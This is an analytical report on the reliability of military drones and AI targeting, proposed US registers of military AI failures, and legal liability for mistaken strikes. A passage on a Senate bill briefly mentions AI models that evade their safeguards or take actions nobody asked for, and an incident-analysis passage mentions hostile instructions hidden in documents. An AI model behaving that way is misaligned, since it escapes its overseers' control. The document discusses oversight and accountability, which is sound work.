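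The company has since acknowledged that both Altius and Ghost struggled early on, in conditions where many drones had effective hit rates of 10 to 15%. This is a rough figure for drones in general, so Altius's rate may have been higher or lower. A hundred drones would have been too few to measure that rate precisely, because 12 hits in 100 attacks are consistent with a true rate from 6% to 20%.

Other evidence on Altius is more favourable but no more exact. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to send more Altius drones to Ukraine. The British defence ministry said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said they had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment because weapon performance is secret.

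Anduril responded to the press reports by writing, "We do fail … a lot." It argued that journalists had picked a few bad days out of thousands of tests a year, and that engineers learn from pushing equipment until it breaks. Madeline Hart agreed in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that an explosion on the test range is better than one in battle. Hart co-wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, so she is not a neutral judge, but she is right on this point, because a developer whose prototypes never crash is probably not testing them hard enough.

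The argument justifies failures in development, but it is a much weaker justification for selling a system as ready while those failures continue. Anduril had described Altius as battle-ready, and Luckey delivered the first batch to Taiwan three months before the Florida crashes. The argument also applies poorly to the boats in May 2025, because sailors had to clear a hazard from the water overnight.

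A large number of tests also does not show that failures are rare. Anduril told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. A customer needs the number of failures for the current version, along with the weather and jamming during each flight. Independent checks would be more persuasive than the maker's own count, but the Pentagon's test office has had fewer people to do them since the 2025 cuts.

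### How quickly makers correct faults

Anduril's better argument is that it repairs faults quickly. Its engineers have been in Ukraine almost continuously, working beside the units that use its drones, collecting data and installing updates. This lets users influence the design early, which Ding found was missing from Patriot's development.

How long a fix takes depends on the fault. Anduril itself gives two examples. When a software problem made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, the company paused the demonstration and flew the drone successfully two days later. The Ghost drone's trouble with jamming required a substantial redesign, and the new model, Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023, 22 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

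Faults continued after the redesign. A Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. The company said soldiers flew Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties in the same exercise. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance but said units had found a problem that a test range in Florida would not have revealed, with the power supply in extreme cold.

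Fast updates help only if someone can tell whether they work. An army needs roughly 700 attacks with each version to distinguish a drone that hits 10% of the time from one that hits 15%. Ukraine can collect that much data. A deputy prime minister said the country had sent a million drones to the front in 2024, or about 2,700 a day, and that 96% were Ukrainian-made. Local makers therefore have far more results to learn from than foreign ones, and they are close enough to drive to the users.

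Taiwan could not count on the same process. Its army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. If China attacked, Taiwan might have to use them all in the first days of the war, before an engineer in California could correct a shared fault. A country that stockpiles drones for a future war should therefore demand better evidence that they work before buying them than a country that fires them every day.

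### Germany's conditional orders

Germany is also buying drones in the hope of deterring a war. On 25 February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved contracts worth €268 million each with two German start-ups, according to C4ISRNET's *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). Helsing will supply its HX-2 and Stark will supply its Virtus. Both are loitering munitions, drones that circle until an operator orders an attack and are destroyed when they strike.

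| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus |
|---|---|---|
| First order | €268 million | €268 million |
| Number of drones | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Average cost per drone | about €62,000 | about €122,000 |
| Ceiling the ministry wanted | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion |
| Ceiling parliament set | €1 billion | €1 billion |

The numbers of drones come from Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, and the ministry's original ceilings come from DroneXL (2026). Each average is the whole sum divided by the number of drones, so each drone costs less if the sum also covers training or spare parts.

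The threat from Russia gave Germany a reason to hurry. The drones are meant first for the German brigade in Lithuania, on NATO's eastern flank, which would be among the first units to fight if Russia attacked. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius said that loitering munitions had become crucial in Ukraine and that Germany was drawing on Ukrainian experience and on cooperation over armaments. Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement* reports that he also warned that nobody could know whether drones would stay so important. This uncertainty is a good reason not to stockpile large numbers of one model.

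Germany also chose German makers, and a third order is expected to go to Rheinmetall, an established arms company. A domestic supplier is easier to supervise and doesn't need a foreign government's permission to export. Having several suppliers also gives the army an alternative if one design fails. But a preference for home suppliers can exclude a better foreign drone, so the trials need to compare the German models with foreign ones too.

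Parliament made further purchases conditional. C4ISRNET reports that the options in the contracts depend on the systems proving technologically mature and on lawmakers agreeing. Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that spending above the €1 billion ceiling needs renewed approval, while Großwald reports that any further spending does. Either version is stricter than the ministry's original plan, which could have reached more than €4 billion.

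The first orders have conditions too. osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering "Kamikaze" Drones* reports that the drones must meet set qualification standards and the armed forces' requirements before the ministry can spend the full contract sum. STARK (2026) likewise announced that it would deliver several thousand systems within two years "following successful qualification". It said that Virtus had already proved accurate and reliable in extensive joint tests with the German forces. As the seller, Stark has an interest in saying so, and qualification standards are meant to keep the army from having to rely on such claims.

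The protection these terms give depends on the pass mark and the number of attacks. If a drone hits 8 targets out of 10, its true hit rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If it hits 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. Fifty HX-2s would cost about €3.1 million, little more than 1% of the first order. The testers of American missile defence could argue that each interceptor was too expensive to use up in a test, but that argument doesn't apply to a buyer of 4,300 drones. Some of the fifty attacks should be carried out under jamming and some in a Lithuanian winter, since the brigade will probably face both.

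The Pentagon has also begun to tie small-drone orders to trials. In September 2026 it announced the winners of a competition called the Gauntlet and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Choosing drones by trial is better than choosing them by concept. But top scores in a short competition are partly due to luck, so the Pentagon should expect the winners to do somewhat worse afterwards and should keep counting their failures.

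### Why a drone that often misses can be worth buying

The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. The prices in the table are invented. The last column shows how many drones an attacker has to send for a 90% chance of at least one hit, assuming the misses are independent.

| Price per drone | Hit rate | Average cost per hit | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | $10,000 | 22 |
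| $1,000 | 15% | $6,667 | 15 |
| $3,000 | 30% | $10,000 | 7 |
| $3,000 | 60% | $5,000 | 3 |

A drone that misses nine times out of ten can still be cost-effective against a tank worth millions. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, gave the example of a $100,000 drone attacking a $2 billion ship. Even if only one drone in a hundred got through, each hit would cost the attacker $10 million, or 0.5% of the ship's price.

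The same arithmetic applies to AI guidance. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last part of an attack, and software that can follow the target without the link should prevent some misses. If the software triples the price of a drone, it has to triple the hit rate to pay for itself. A slightly smaller improvement can still justify buying it, because a crew that launches seven drones instead of 22 spends less time where the enemy can find it.

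At the early Ukrainian hit rates of 10 to 15%, each hit with an HX-2 would cost between about €410,000 and €620,000. That would be acceptable against an air-defence radar but wasteful against a lorry. Germany therefore needs a much higher hit rate from the HX-2 than a Ukrainian unit needs from $1,000 drones.

The last column of the table is also optimistic. If one jammer defeats every drone of a given model, then 22 of them will all miss. An army can protect itself by mixing models that navigate in different ways, but each system requires its own skills. Marks described a special forces unit that was using six to eight systems, which he wanted to cut to one or two.

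### Misses and wrong targets

A drone's low price makes a low hit rate acceptable only if a miss merely wastes the drone. That is often the case, as when a jammed drone comes down in a field. But a drone that destroys an ambulance has also missed its intended target, and its low price doesn't make that error acceptable. A hit rate of 15% doesn't show what happened in the other 85% of attacks, and a buyer has to know how many of those hit the wrong target.

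Better guidance can reduce misses without reducing hits on wrong targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army launches 1,000 drones by remote control. They hit 100 correct targets and 5 wrong ones, and the other 895 hit nothing. With AI guidance, 1,000 drones hit 500 correct targets and 25 wrong ones. The rate of correct hits rises from 10% to 50%. The army makes no more mistakes per correct target hit, but if it launches as many drones as before, it will hit five times as many vehicles and buildings by mistake.

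Misses and wrong targets also have different causes. A miss usually comes from jamming, weather or a mechanical fault. A wrong target may come from an operator who misjudged the image on the screen, or from software that was following a tank and switched to a tractor when the tank drove behind a barn. If the radio link is down by then, the operator can't call off the attack. Designers can reduce this risk by making the drone abort whenever the software's confidence in its target drops, but this will cause more misses. That is usually worthwhile for a cheap drone, although the Air Force's overconfident target recogniser shows that the software's confidence needs testing too.

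Testing for wrong targets can be cheaper than testing for hits because it doesn't require an explosion. Germany's testers could fly the same drone repeatedly without a warhead over a range with tanks, tractors, buses and the army's own vehicles, cut the radio link at different moments and record what the software tries to follow. If the software selects no wrong target in 300 varied runs, the testers can be fairly confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%.

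## Accident reports and the proposed register of military AI failures

The US military has counted accidents with its aircraft, ships and vehicles for decades. But it sorts them by cost and injury, and when an AI system proposes a wrong target and an analyst rejects it, there is no cost or injury to record. Two defence bills in Congress would create a central register of AI failures that includes such cases.

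### Mishap classes and the two boards

The Pentagon calls an accident a mishap and grades it by the damage or the worst injury, whichever gives the higher class. These thresholds date from October 2019:

| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
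| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | At least one day away from work |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | A lesser injury that still has to go on record |

The rule on destroyed aircraft does not cover small drones, whose accidents safety officers grade by the drone's price. If a $50,000 drone crashes in an empty field, it is a Class D accident, whatever caused the crash.

The unit involved in a military accident reports it to its service's safety centre. For aircraft, the centres divide the number of accidents by the hours flown, so more flying alone doesn't raise the rate. The rate of Class A aviation accidents rose 55% between fiscal 2020 and 2024, according to figures that Senator Warren's office released in 2025, but no comparable rate exists for military AI.

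After a serious crash, the Air Force normally convenes both a safety board and an accident board. The safety board can extend its promise of confidentiality to the companies that built the equipment. The accident board prepares a report for the public, the families and any legal proceedings. It gets the wreckage analysis and flight data from the safety board, but it has to interview the witnesses again.

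The Supreme Court upheld this secrecy in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot who was severely injured when he ejected from a failing aircraft in 1973 had sued the makers of his ejection equipment. The companies wanted the confidential statements that he and the airman who maintained his parachute had given to safety investigators. The court ruled that freedom of information law did not require the Air Force to release them.

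Confidentiality encourages witnesses to be candid, but because of it, families and lawmakers may never see the frankest account of a death. Information can also fail to reach people entitled to it. GAO found in December 2025 that the services flying the V-22 Osprey, which has a history of fatal crashes, did not routinely share information about its hazards and accidents with one another.

### Failures that no class fits

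The services collect reports of hazards and close calls mainly to protect their own people and equipment, so an analyst who corrects a wrong label has no obvious reason to file one.

Mistaken strikes also fit poorly into accident reporting. If a missile hits where its crew aimed it, nothing has malfunctioned, even if the target was a house full of civilians. Commands usually handle these cases through civilian-harm assessments or special inquiries, like the one on Minab that the Pentagon has not released. These procedures start from a particular strike and may never lead back to the software that suggested it.

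The hardest failure to notice is a gradual loss of accuracy. If an update raises the share of false alarms among a program's detections from 10% to 13%, none of the extra mistakes will look unusual, because analysts are already used to rejecting some detections. Someone would need results from about 1,800 checked detections for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. The records also have to include the correct detections, because the share can't be calculated without them.

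### The House's reporting programme

The House proposal appears in the May 2026 text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would create one programme for the whole Pentagon, covering AI systems from development and testing through to operations. An event would count as an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm
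- operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially reduced the performance or reliability of a mission, in real use or realistic conditions
- behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The last item covers near misses, and the third could cover a loss of accuracy after an update, if someone measures it. The programme would also accept reports of vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an enemy could exploit or that affect a whole system.

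A designated official would receive the reports and decide whether each needed a local, programme-office or department-wide response. For the most serious group, the Pentagon would have to write a plan of correction and confirm that any fixes were in place before units continued using the system. This is the strongest provision in either bill, and it would have suited Patriot's clock fault in 1991. But it would apply only if the official put a report in the most serious group, and during a war the official would be under pressure to choose a lower one.

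The programme must give investigators a way to get logs and model information promptly. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without retaliation for the report alone. Each year from 2027 to 2031, Congress would receive an unclassified account of the number of reports, how officials had classified them and the main trends, with a secret annex if necessary.

The text leaves much to the Pentagon. It requires "prompt" reports but sets no deadline in hours or days, and it gives no start date for the programme. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the programme the first of its kind but found most of its details vague, except for the protection of people who report incidents.

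Good records are more urgent because another section of the House text sets a goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon would have to keep a registry of model versions and their performance, which investigators could compare with the incident reports.

### The Senate committee's repository

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is narrower, covering only lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting, for example by helping to validate a target. It would not cover software that sent ammunition to the wrong port, although the House's programme could.

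The Senate text is more specific about what units must report. Reportable incidents include malfunctions that affect the use of force, unexpected behaviour by a weapon, and breakdowns between people and machines that weaken an operator's control. Units must also report any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", so an error that an analyst catches would count.

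The committee also wants systems to keep records of target-selection data, decision logic and operator actions. The records must be good enough for a review after an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill sets no retention period.

The exemptions are harder to follow. The bill exempts supervised defences against sudden or massed attack, which include the usual work of Aegis and Patriot, from its record-keeping rules but not from reporting to the incident repository. On a literal reading, the Army would have to report that a Patriot battery in automatic mode had selected a friendly jet, but would not have to keep the data needed to explain why. Another exemption covers "systems that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer could argue that this includes Maven, although the bill elsewhere applies to targeting software. Congress should remove this ambiguity, because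 records matter most for software whose errors leave no physical evidence.

| | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI systems in the Pentagon | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting |
| Start date | None | None |
| Time limit for reports | "Prompt" | Left to the Pentagon |
| After a serious report | Correction plan, with fixes confirmed before further use | Analysis and sharing of lessons |
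| Protection for people who report | Staff, service members and contractors | Operators who raise concerns about reliability or controls |
| Reports to Congress | Numbers and trends, unclassified, 2027–2031 | Annual report on how the Pentagon carries out the section, until 2037 |

The committee would deal with gradual loss of accuracy mainly through monitoring and retesting after changes. Approval of a weapon would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", so the Pentagon might treat a retrained model as already approved. As Liang notes, the test office would have to make sure that systems still worked as expected, despite its shrinking budget.

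### Reports from AI companies

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill on commercial models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still accurate. The wording that Vincent quotes matches a section already in the Senate committee's defence bill.

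The bill is mainly about spies, theft and sabotage. It also covers models that evade their safeguards or take actions nobody asked for. An operator may not recognise this behaviour, but the developer may have seen it in its own tests. The bill is much less suited to ordinary mistakes. A company like Anthropic can't access its model once the Pentagon has installed it, so it can't see or report the errors the model makes in use. The Pentagon would have to tell suppliers about those failures, as well as hear from them about failures in testing.

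### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House narrowly passed its own bill on 22 July with the AI reporting programme still in it. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the committee's bill because of the war with Iran and the cost.

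In mid-November Senator Tim Kaine expected lawmakers to settle the defence policy and spending bills together (Defense Daily's *Kaine: NDAA Conference, DoD Approps Heading For Resolution On Similar Timeline*). By early December there was no sign that either register had become law. Negotiators can merge the two texts even if the full Senate never votes on its committee's version, as they did for the 2022 and 2023 defence acts. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bills lapse and lawmakers will have to reintroduce them.

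### One near miss under each set of rules

Suppose engineers install a new model in a headquarters' targeting software on a Monday. On Wednesday the software marks six lorries as mobile missile launchers, with 92% confidence, and staff put them on a list for attack that evening. An analyst opens a newer image, sees that the lorries are carrying grain and takes them off the list. Two colleagues have rejected similar misidentifications that week without telling anyone.

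Under current rules, this is not a mishap of any class, because nothing broke and nobody was hurt. The software may have stored the three rejections, but no rule requires anyone to look at them together and connect them with Monday's update.

The House's programme would probably count the case as a near miss, because it is easy to foresee a tired analyst not opening the newer image and the drivers being killed. Officials who wanted fewer reports could argue that the human check was part of the process and had worked. If officials accepted the report, they could order new tests or restrict the software. They would have to confirm a fix before further use only if they judged the problem serious enough for a department-wide response. If they classed it as local, the text would not require any particular response.

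The Senate's rule is less open to dispute, since the software had selected targets that the commander did not want to hit. The analyst would have to report the selection even though the attack never happened. The repository's staff might then notice the other two cases, if the colleagues reported them. But the repository's rules would not require anyone to stop using the new model. The duty to keep records is also weak here, because the bill ties it to reviews after an engagement and there was no engagement.

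The October bill would add little unless the Pentagon told the supplier. A final law could improve on both registers by combining the Senate's definition of what to report with the House's rule on what must happen afterwards.

### What investigators need in the log

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines what investigators would need after a failure by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence. The cause may be in the system itself, such as its training data, or in its surroundings, such as hostile instructions hidden in a document. The agent may also have misunderstood what its user wanted. To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools it used.

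For the grain lorries, the most useful evidence would be the original image and an exact copy of the model. Engineers could then run Monday's version and the previous one on that image. If only Monday's version identified the lorries as launchers, the engineers would suspect the update. If both did, they could look for a gap in the training data or a change in the images, such as a new camera or low winter light.

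The Senate's phrase "decision logic" may overstate what can be recorded, because a learned model has no readable rules. Keeping the inputs, settings and model would be more useful than having the software generate an explanation. Another section of the Senate bill would help by requiring AI suppliers to keep an inventory of model versions, changes, training data and performance, and to deliver an update within 48 hours of a request.

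Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for still images. At five megabytes each, 10,000 logged detections a day would take up about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard drives. Continuous video needs far more space, but a command could keep only the minutes around each detection.

Public databases can't replace these logs. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, and the OECD's incident monitor rely mainly on press reports. They can record that journalists linked Lavender to deaths in Gaza, or that robot boats collided off California, but they can't supply the model version, the score or the number of correct decisions. The grain lorries would never appear in them. Their number of military cases mostly reflects what reporters have managed to find out. They are still useful for keeping press accounts together, especially after a government withdraws its own reports.

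### Secrecy, workload and blame

The most serious objection to a register is that it could help an enemy. If an adversary learned that a recogniser mistakes launchers under a certain kind of netting for lorries, it would use that netting to hide its launchers. A central register would also be a better target for spies than the same facts scattered across a hundred offices. These are good reasons to classify the details and limit who can read them, but American crews are also in danger if they don't know about a system's weaknesses. The Army's experience at Dhahran suggests that warnings must be specific to be useful.

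Totals are much less sensitive. The Pentagon could publish the number of reports, the share that led to a correction and the average time to make one, without naming any system. The House text requires an unclassified report to Congress but does not require anyone to publish it. The Pentagon would probably resist, since it took even its old test reports offline in July.

Requiring a written report for every error would create a workload problem. Suppose analysts review 1,000 recommendations a day and reject 100. If each written report took 15 minutes, the reports would take 25 staff hours a day. Picking a reason from a short on-screen list, at five seconds per rejection, would take about eight minutes a day. Written reports could then be reserved for cases that had reached an attack list and for sudden rises in rejections.

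Fear of blame is harder to remove. Under the Senate text, the Pentagon would imitate aviation reporting systems, the best-known American example of which relies on an agency other than the aviation regulator. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reported within ten days. Neither bill has anyone outside the Pentagon receive and anonymise reports, so an analyst would report to the organisation that decides on promotions.

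The House text protects people only from punishment for the report itself. That limit is sensible, because otherwise an officer who had ignored warnings could escape discipline by filing a report. The text also bars the Pentagon from acting against a company solely because of its report, but the reports are also meant to inform procurement. A company that reports its faults may therefore lose the next contract to one that hides them.

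Neither text settles whether a legal investigator could see witness statements made to the register. Congress could copy the aviation boards by keeping the statements confidential while giving the logs to both kinds of inquiry. Witnesses are less candid when a court may read their statements, but that possibility doesn't change what a log records.

Protection alone will not make the numbers comparable. Suppose one command reports 40 wrong recommendations out of 10,000 and another reports 5 out of 200. The first has eight times as many errors, but its error rate is 0.4%, compared with 2.5% for the second. Under the House text, Congress would receive only the count. If the law also required each command to report how many recommendations it had checked, commanders would have less reason to discourage reports, and Congress could tell whether the software was improving.

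## Who can be held legally responsible

A register of failures could supply evidence for a court case, but victims would still need a defendant they can legally pursue. They might try to bring a claim against the state that used the weapon, the people who ordered or carried out the attack, or the company that made the equipment. Each claim requires different proof, and American law has blocked most suits over mistakes in combat before a court considered the evidence.

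### The state

A state is legally responsible when its conduct breaks one of its international obligations. Its soldiers' acts count as its own, even when the soldiers exceed their orders. A claimant can show that the armed forces broke a rule, for example by failing to check a target properly, without having to find a guilty individual.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible when its forces attack a civilian object by honest mistake. On a strict view, the state breaks the rule against attacking civilians whenever its forces aim at a civilian object, whatever they believed it was. On a lenient view, the state is responsible only if a reasonable commander with the same information would have avoided the mistake. Crootof points out that a state that has broken no rule owes nothing, so on the lenient view the victims of a reasonable mistake have no claim.

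Even a strong claim needs a court with jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Flight 655, relying on two aviation treaties and a 1955 treaty of friendship. They settled in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States expressed deep regret but admitted no liability, and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The United States has since ended the friendship treaty, and the aviation treaties don't cover a school, so Iran could not sue over Minab on the same basis.

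### Commanders and operators

A criminal court has to establish what the accused was thinking. A commander acts with intent if he means to attack civilians. He is reckless if he knows there is a substantial risk of hitting them and takes it without justification. If he should have noticed the risk but didn't, he is only negligent, and negligence is not normally enough for a war crime.

International courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in Galić (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo, that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) is normally stricter, requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack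 during conflict* (2026) treats the Minab attack as a war crime if it was intentional, but notes that recklessness has also been considered an appropriate standard.

Captain Rogers of the Vincennes thought he was firing at a fighter, and the Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles. An honest belief of this kind, even a careless one, rules out intent.

National military law can punish less serious fault. An American service member who fails to perform a known duty, even if only through negligence, commits dereliction of duty. Convictions are still hard to get. In 1994 two US fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled one officer, a crew member of a radar aircraft, and he was acquitted.

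Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for crimes committed by people under his effective control if he knew or had reason to know about them and failed to prevent or punish them. "Had reason to know" is easier to prove than actual knowledge. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. A computer can't commit one, and an operator who believes its false label usually hasn't either. Prosecutors would therefore have to charge the commander over his own decision to attack, and prove intent or recklessness.

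### What a known error rate changes

A documented failure rate can help prove that an officer knew of a risk, not just that he should have known. An officer who has read that a system gets one name in ten wrong can't claim he was unaware of the risk. But this applies only to people who were told the rate. The Army did not tell its Patriot crews that the system had mislabelled aircraft in earlier tests, so those tests are evidence against the people who received the results, not against the crews. Senior officers therefore have a reason not to ask for test results, although a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

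A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, and the law sets no maximum error rate.

A known error rate is most damaging legally when a quick check would have reduced it. Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes from a list on which 10% of the names are wrong, and an hour's work on each name would cut the error rate to 4%. That work would prevent 60 wrongful attacks and take about 17 analyst hours for each one prevented. An army would struggle to call this infeasible unless the targets would escape in the meantime. If +972's account of Lavender is right, the officers who spent 20 seconds on each name were probably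 in breach of the duty to take feasible precautions, because the army expected to find the suspects at home night after night and so had time to check.

An army could defend its choice of software by arguing that if analysts working by hand are wrong 15% of the time, software that is wrong 10% of the time is the more careful choice, and a rule that punished its use would protect fewer civilians. It could add that such a rule would make armies that measure their errors easier to convict than armies that don't. Both arguments are sound, but they don't justify skipping a further check.

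The law also requires commanders to treat a school or a house as civilian when they are in doubt. Just Security considers a functioning school clearly civilian. The staff who reviewed Minab would answer that they had no doubt the site was military, because the record described a naval facility. This answer is weaker if they knew that many of the records were old, since a known rate of bad records is a reason for doubt.

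The same knowledge affects proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Just Security* notes that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected almost no civilian harm. But an officer who knows that, say, one old record in 100 is wrong and the building has 150 people inside can't honestly estimate zero deaths, because the expected toll is 1.5 per strike.

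These duties fall on people who plan attacks, and the officials who bought the software can usually say that they did not plan any. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* reads the verification rule as applying to a specific targeting decision, not to the general regulation of military technology. But it argues that the duty covers every stage of that decision, including when software classifies an object. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute goes further, arguing that if staff could have set a targeting platform to flag old data and failed to do so, that failure alone would breach the duty. Her argument applies to Minab only if Maven offered such a setting in February, which is disputed.

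### When an error rate makes an attack indiscriminate

An attack is indiscriminate if it isn't aimed at a specific military target, or if it uses a weapon that can't be aimed at one or whose effects can't be limited. Courts have used measured error rates to judge this. In 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the rockets could miss by about a kilometre at that range, which made them incapable of hitting specific targets, and convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić.

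The figure needs evidence to support it, though. In 2011 the same tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because the judges counted shells that fell more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. He was acquitted on appeal in 2012, and all five appeal judges agreed that the trial court had not justified the 200-metre standard. A court might reject an error rate measured on a test range in summer for the same reason if the attack took place in snow.

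Lavender would be a harder case than the Orkan. Picking residents of Gaza at random would produce the wrong person about 98 times in 100, so a list that is wrong 10 times in 100 distinguishes fighters from civilians, though not nearly well enough to justify skipping checks. The duty to verify is therefore a better basis for a claim than the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

An officer who approves one name from a target list thinks the man is probably a militant, but a commander who approves the procedure for 1,000 strikes can expect about 100 attacks on the wrong person. The commander's position is much closer to the ICC's test of knowing what will follow in the ordinary course of events. A defence lawyer would reply that any general who orders 1,000 air strikes knows that some will go wrong, and that the law doesn't make every air campaign a crime. That doesn't excuse a commander who could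 easily have removed most of the errors. But a prosecutor would still have to persuade judges, who are used to judging one attack at a time, to look at the procedure as a whole.

### How the UN mission reasoned about Minab

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the investigators used satellite images, videos and expert advice, and interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters.

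The reasoning can be set out in steps:

- American forces fired the missiles, since no other party to the war had Tomahawks.
- Public sources showed that the building was a school.
- The school was the intended point of impact, because missiles hit it more than once.
- The United States had neither updated its database nor verified that the building was military.
- This went "beyond mere negligence", because the United States knew of a substantial risk and ignored it.

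Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the UN mission inferred recklessness partly from actions and statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth that dismissed measures to protect civilians.

The first four steps are well supported, but the last is much weaker. A failure to check shows carelessness, but the mission needed evidence that somebody was aware of the risk. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely* quotes a remark Hegseth made early in the war about "stupid rules of engagement". The strike took place on the first day, so he probably spoke after it, and a general attitude is poor evidence of what officers knew about one building. CNN's report that senior commanders set aside alerts about old records would be far better evidence, if the Pentagon's files confirm it.

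The label "indiscriminate" is also awkward for missiles that hit the building they were aimed at, so the mission needed recklessness to justify it. In March, Amnesty International (2026) had said that if the attackers failed to recognise the school, this was gross negligence and a serious violation of the law. If they knew a school was there and took no precautions, such as striking at night, Amnesty wanted the attack investigated as a war crime. Bo thinks the failures were so obvious that it would be hard to argue that nobody had accepted the risk. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded more narrowly that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such a failure is enough for state responsibility, and this is the safer finding on the public evidence.

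Some lawyers critical of the war were not persuaded by the mission's analysis either. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) says American forces have undoubtedly committed war crimes in Iran but rejects the mission's analysis. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

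The mission used a different argument about a second strike that day, on a sports centre in Lamerd, where it counted 22 dead. It attributed the attack to the Precision Strike Missile, a new American weapon that scatters tungsten pellets over a wide area. The mission found that nobody could limit the missile's effects in a populated district as the law requires. This finding resembles the Orkan case because it depends on how the weapon works, not on what anyone knew about the site. US Central Command denies responsibility for the strike.

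The findings are not legally binding. The State Department said it gave them no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Prosecutors can use them as evidence, but neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC, and the United States could veto a UN Security Council referral. Any trial would probably have to take place in the United States or a country that claims the right to try war crimes committed anywhere.

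### Makers and the government contractor defence

The Supreme Court decided *Boyle v. United Technologies* on 27 June 1988, six days before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, had drowned because he could not get out of his helicopter after it crashed off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

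By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets these conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

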